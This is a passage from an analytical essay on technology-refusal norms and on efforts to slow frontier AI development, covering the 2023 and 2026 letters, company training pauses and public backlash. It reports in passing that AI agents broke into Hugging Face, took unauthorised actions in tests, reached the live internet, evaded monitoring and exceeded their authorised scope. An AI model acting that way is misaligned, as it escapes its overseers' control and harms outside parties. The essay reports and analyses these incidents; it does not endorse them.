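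Law eventually restricted the specialists, which the companies' promises could not bind. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and forbade arrests based on a face match alone. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, and it allows police to use live face recognition to identify people in public only in narrow cases.

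Some of these rules didn't last. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban two years later. Amazon paused police use of its face recognition software for a year to give Congress time to regulate the technology, but Congress passed no law regulating police use in that year.

### Does refusal only move the work elsewhere?

Critics of such norms claim that when well-known suppliers refuse, the practice shifts to suppliers that fewer people watch. Two numbers decide how much this matters. Let L be the share of the refused work that other suppliers take over, and let k be the harm they do per use compared with the supplier that refused. Refusing reduces the total harm only if

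*kL* < 1.

Suppose the refusing suppliers did 10 percent of the work and other suppliers take over 90 percent of that. If the replacements are equally careful, total harm falls by 1 percent. If they do 20 percent more harm per use, *kL* is 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, and total harm rises by 0.8 percent.

The face recognition suppliers that refused had a small share of the market, so their refusal probably had little direct effect in either direction. For any customer who did switch to Clearview, k was plausibly above 1, given Clearview's methods. Project Maven fits the critics' claim better, since Google left and Palantir built a larger business there. But Palantir is a well-known company, and there is no evidence on whether Google would have been more careful with the same targets.

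The opposing claim is that refusal still makes a practice harder to carry out and prepares the way for laws. The dispute with Anthropic supports the first half of this claim. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work in September and expected to finish by October. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal only on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon replaced Anthropic on paper in less than a day, but the actual switch took about seven months. It only had to go through this once, though, and it now has several suppliers to choose from.

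The evidence that the withdrawals led to legislation is weaker. San Francisco's ban came a year before the June withdrawals, and Washington State had passed a face recognition law, which Microsoft supported, in March 2020. Campaigners and lawmakers were already working on restrictions, and the same protests influenced both companies and councils. The withdrawals may have helped by leaving fewer large companies with a reason to lobby against a ban, but a company that has stopped selling can also lobby for a weak law that lets it start again. Civil-liberties groups accused Microsoft of lobbying for a weak law in Washington State.

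The two cases differ more in their customers than in their suppliers. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and none could punish Amazon for refusing to sell to it. City councils and state legislatures can also ban their police from using a technology. The Pentagon is a single buyer that can blacklist a supplier across its contracts, and only Congress, the president or the courts can bind it. A supplier that refuses the police can hope that local laws will soon hold its rivals to the same rule. Anthropic's rivals had signed before any legislature could act, and no law requires them to keep the two exceptions that Anthropic refused to give up.

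## A norm about speed: slowing frontier AI development

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it lost a customer and went on improving its models. A company that slows its frontier research may lose customers everywhere to rivals that don't, so it would sacrifice far more by following a norm about speed than one about use. The practice is also harder to define, because people who want developers to slow down may mean any of three things that a company could do separately: train no larger models, stop short of recursive self-improvement, or only make slower progress in general.

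### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* names Elon Musk and the politician Andrew Yang among the signatories, along with Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause.

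No leading developer announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six-month pause he had asked for would have ended.

Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not signed the letter, but in May they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the risk seriously, and they probably succeeded. But the statement didn't name any practice, so signing it didn't commit anyone to stop anything. Each company could now be sure that its rivals were worried,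 but had no more reason than before to expect them to slow down.

### Agreement in public

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). These tools would give society more time if AI began to improve itself faster than people could understand or control it.

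The 2026 letter called for the ability to stop later, not for a pause or slower work on present models, and it left open what the tools should be. Someone could sign it and start a training run the same day without contradiction. This probably helps explain who signed. The people who could have ordered the immediate stop demanded in the 2023 letter did not sign that one, but the 2026 signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the 2026 letter as companies.

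Some signatories were more impatient. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, no developer has a threshold of zero, so none would stop first and start a cascade.

Amodei went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally, but he committed Anthropic only to the first. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI as agreeing with Amodei within 24 hours. Their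 replies ranged from Altman's promise that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators to Musk's post "Dario is right".

Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if assurance would be enough, this isn't a true prisoner's dilemma. Each company then has a threshold, perhaps a very high one, that an agreement could meet. Public statements can't show whether assurance would be enough, because a company that would race regardless also has reason to say it would slow down if others did.

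A better test is whether companies accept checks that would expose them if they cheated. There had been some movement on this by 19 November, when *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators". Legislation had moved less. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the bill left out some ideas and that Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz considered it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a bill as late as September.

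Coordination also carries a legal risk, because competitors who agree to hold back products can violate competition law. This may be why Anthropic keeps asking for a "lawful" mechanism. The spokesperson's statement in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* is also narrower than Amodei's essay, because it concerns the pace at which companies release powerful models. A company could release models slowly and still use unreleased ones to speed up its own research, the practice that most worries the signatories.

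Outsiders suspected that the warnings served the companies' interests. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts pointed out that the warnings could help the companies shape the rules for their industry and appeal to investors before they sold shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that they drew attention away from harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in war. But the warnings also had financial costs. AI shares fell after Amodei's essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

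### What the companies did

Anthropic had already weakened its main promise to slow down. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels without specified protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this could have obliged Anthropic to pause even while its competitors continued. Anthropic had in effect volunteered to be a committed minority. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

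Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *ai company anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. A kinder interpretation is that Anthropic had come to doubt it could keep the promise, in which case rivals learned something true about its threshold. Either way, Anthropic had been one of the few companies promising to stop first, and it withdrew that promise five months before staff across the industry asked for a way to slow down.

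Then came three pauses in two months.

| Company | Trigger | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

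*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety during the first pause. In one of Anthropic's two incidents, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, which may have slowed its product development more than the pause did.

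OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The second ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that some agents had reached the live internet. OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. In an earlier pilot review, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had separately found ways for agents to evade monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

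Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of OpenAI's actions in these months, this looks the most like restraint, since a finished model is worth a great deal. But an assistant that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and customers might have rejected it.

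By mid-November both companies had released newer models. On 9 November Anthropic introduced an upgraded version of its best model, which it offers to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2 and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Customers who had expected GPT-6.1 in October therefore waited a few weeks for its successor.

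The two releases show how close the competition was. For their top models, both companies charged $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's model was three points behind Anthropic's on one widely used index of capability, and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind OpenAI's. A company that stopped for several months could therefore easily fall from first place to third.

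AI self-improvement also advanced. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI tightened its monitoring as a result, but it released the model about nine weeks after Altman had agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, and Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first release since METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

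### Who paid a price

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the "MisAnthropic" statement. Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 of them, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The psychologist Steven Pinker and two Nobel laureates also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

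The Future of Life Institute also condemned Anthropic the same day, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic the "most guilty" of the AI companies on self-improvement because its executives warned the public about it and advertised it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute also listed the dropped pledge and cited METR's evidence that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to support a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

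Seven weeks earlier, the institute had called for pressure on the whole industry. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded to a call by several heads of state for international control of frontier AI. He endorsed an appeal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe. He also warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return.

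The condemnation had no visible effect on investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that its shares rose on their first day, leaving the company worth about $1.75 trillion, while the main American indexes fell more than 2 percent. The sale is a poor test of the statement's effect, because Anthropic set the share price on the day the statement came out and investors had hardly any time to react. It is better evidence of how investors responded to the preceding ten weeks, when Amodei and his own staff were warning publicly about how dangerous the product might become.

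Employees have more power to punish a developer than petitioners do. Shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team there, announced that he had left too, according to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*. Samuel Marks, who stayed, wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". In TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he says the companies keep going because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals are racing them. Two known departures are a small loss for a company of Anthropic's size, and the share sale made thousands of the remaining employees millionaires.

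Amodei disputed the charge that Anthropic gives up nothing. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of the company's failings, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that involved sacrifice, including its support for a Californian safety law, aggressive filtering of biological information, the dispute with the Pentagon and a delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. They are evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. But of these four decisions, only the Mythos delay slowed its own frontier work, while Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power.

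### Tipping, talk or a reaction to accidents

The pauses are the main evidence that a norm is tipping. In 2023 no leading developer stopped training because others had asked it to. In 2026 two of them stopped within weeks of each other and announced it, while preparing to sell shares. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the pauses were a "success story" for the July letter. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety. When reporters asked OpenAI what it had to gain from its warnings, a spokesperson cited its training pause. These are signs of a normative expectation, since a company advertises a pause only if it thinks others will approve.

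The September pause offers some further support. One research model had gained limited internet access, a much smaller failure than the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models. If a norm was forming, we would expect smaller incidents to trigger wider pauses. But this was also the company's second serious containment failure in ten weeks, and a prudent manager might react more strongly to a second failure even without a norm.

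The incidents explain the pattern of pauses better than a norm does. Employees of Google and Meta also signed the July letter, and Google's leaders agreed with Amodei in September, but neither company is known to have paused training. The two companies that paused were those whose models had attacked outsiders. They stopped to repair the systems used to contain their models, and OpenAI resumed once it had done so, without waiting for a rival to promise anything. The incidents had also helped prompt the letter, so the letter may have come before the pauses without causing them.

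A norm may still have affected how OpenAI responded to the accident. The company could have repaired its systems quietly while training continued. It may have announced a pause because its staff had just signed a letter about slowing down, or because it feared regulators. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered.

What people say about speed has clearly changed more than what they do. In 2023 the heads of the leading companies would not sign a letter about slowing down. In 2026 several of them called for a slowdown in the same weekend, and a majority of researchers may have agreed. But after training resumed in October, both OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable models within seven weeks. The July signatories had asked for tools to use later, and Amodei had asked for coordination that didn't yet exist. Both positions are compatible with racing in the meantime,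 so the releases weren't necessarily hypocritical. However, a norm that permits racing until everyone has agreed to stop can last a long time without slowing anyone down.

What people say about slowing down has probably passed a tipping point. The incidents probably caused the pauses, and the change in talk made the companies more willing to announce them. This inference rests on a few months of evidence from very few companies. It would be wrong if a developer that had suffered no incident held back a training run because a rival had done so, or if companies began to lose staff and partners for refusing to slow down.

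Even pauses that began as repairs could lead to an agreement to pause at fixed levels of capability. Pausing after a serious incident may serve as the kind of intermediate norm that La Ferrara describes, since a company loses only a few weeks and its rivals may soon have to pause too. If such pauses became routine, the agreement would be a smaller change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that frontier development needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

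### Would stigma slow the field?

In May 2023 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, predicted that pressure would come from the public instead of from companies watching one another. He thought people would come to see AI development as evil, and that this could delay human-level AI more effectively than regulation. Science fiction had already taught people to fear AI, and he expected harms they could easily picture, such as lost jobs, artificial sexual partners and killings by drones, to direct that fear at real companies.

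Miller described four ways stigma would hold back the field. Researchers would leave for other well-paid work because they are used to being admired and have no experience of being despised. Investors would avoid AI as some avoid tobacco and weapons. Suppliers, from chip makers to lawyers and caterers, would fear being stigmatized by association. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws against AI development, as they did against human cloning after it became morally repugnant in the 1990s, and ordinary people would report offenders.

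This kind of stigma could overcome a weakness of refusals inside companies, which is that an insider has to go first. In the earlier payoff formula, let *a* be 3 and both *b* and *c* be 1, so that a researcher refuses once half of her colleagues do. If public contempt lowers everyone's payoff from continuing by 1 unit, whatever colleagues think, her private gain falls to zero and her threshold falls to 25 percent. If it lowers the payoff by 2 units, her threshold is zero and she refuses at once.

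By late 2026 Miller had been right about the backlash, at least against data centres, but it had not yet deprived the field of much staff, money or hardware. A few researchers had left in protest, but investors had given Anthropic a record sum, and suppliers were selling it enormous amounts of computing power. Miller's forecast ran to 2043, so it may still come true, but the largest companies are becoming richer and harder to deprive of these resources.

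Critics objected that "AI" is too broad a category to stigmatise. When a company sells an offensive sexual chatbot, people blame that company, and more respectable developers can join in the condemnation. Human cloning is a single procedure with few customers, whereas millions of people use AI at work and would have to condemn something they find useful. The internet and video games also provoked moral disapproval but were not banned. A narrower stigma on recursive self-improvement would avoid much of this problem. But the public can't see recursive self-improvement happening, and Miller's argument depends on harms that people can picture.

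The issue could also polarise. In the experiments by Ehret and colleagues, the change stopped spreading once the options carried political images, and Donald Trump has already called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. If calling for a slowdown becomes a mark of his opponents, many of his supporters will reject it for that reason alone. So far the dispute hasn't split people into two clear camps. Politicians from both parties have expressed alarm, and the MisAnthropic statement even attracted Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Since he wants AI to go faster, he can't be punishing Anthropic for its speed. He shares the other signatories' complaint that Anthropic says one thing and does another.

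A further problem is that stigma may hit careful developers first. Critics can accuse a company of breaking a promise to slow down only if it made one, so they find more to say against Anthropic than against rivals that warned less. Other companies may conclude that they should promise less. Stigma can also drive out careful researchers faster than others. Suppose half of a field of 1,000 are careful, and stigma drives out 30 percent of the careful ones but only 10 percent of the rest. The field shrinks by a fifth, and the careful share falls from 50 to 44 percent. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the danger comes more from haste or from carelessness.

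### Those who reject a slowdown

Trump objects to a slowdown because he thinks it would help China. In late September, CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place".

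Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can judge its own models and hold back when necessary. That works if the danger comes from a fault in one model, which its developer can fix, but less well if it comes from haste, because a company that delays one model still faces pressure from its competitors' models.

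Others doubt that a slowdown is needed. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Mint that he didn't think an "intelligence explosion" was as real as Anthropic believed, because many bottlenecks would take years to remove (*Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*). If he is right, a pause would delay useful products for little benefit. The pace of work at Anthropic is some evidence against him, but it isn't conclusive, because a company can write code much faster without discovering new methods at the same rate.

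In June, Anthropic wrote that slowing self-improvement would be good, but that doing so in a way that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". This is an argument against one developer slowing down alone, and it weakens as more developers join. Martin also reports a widespread belief in the industry that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible. People with this belief consider an indefinite pause impractical and hope that pacing will leave time to prepare.

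A single developer that rejects a slowdown would make a norm fragile. In the earlier example of five companies that each refuse as long as three others do, if one company never joins, a breach by any of the other four would end the norm. A law could remove this fragility by binding all the American developers at once, and the July signatories addressed their request to the American government. But as long as the American president regards the danger as a hoax, the companies would have to get the assurance they say they need from one another.
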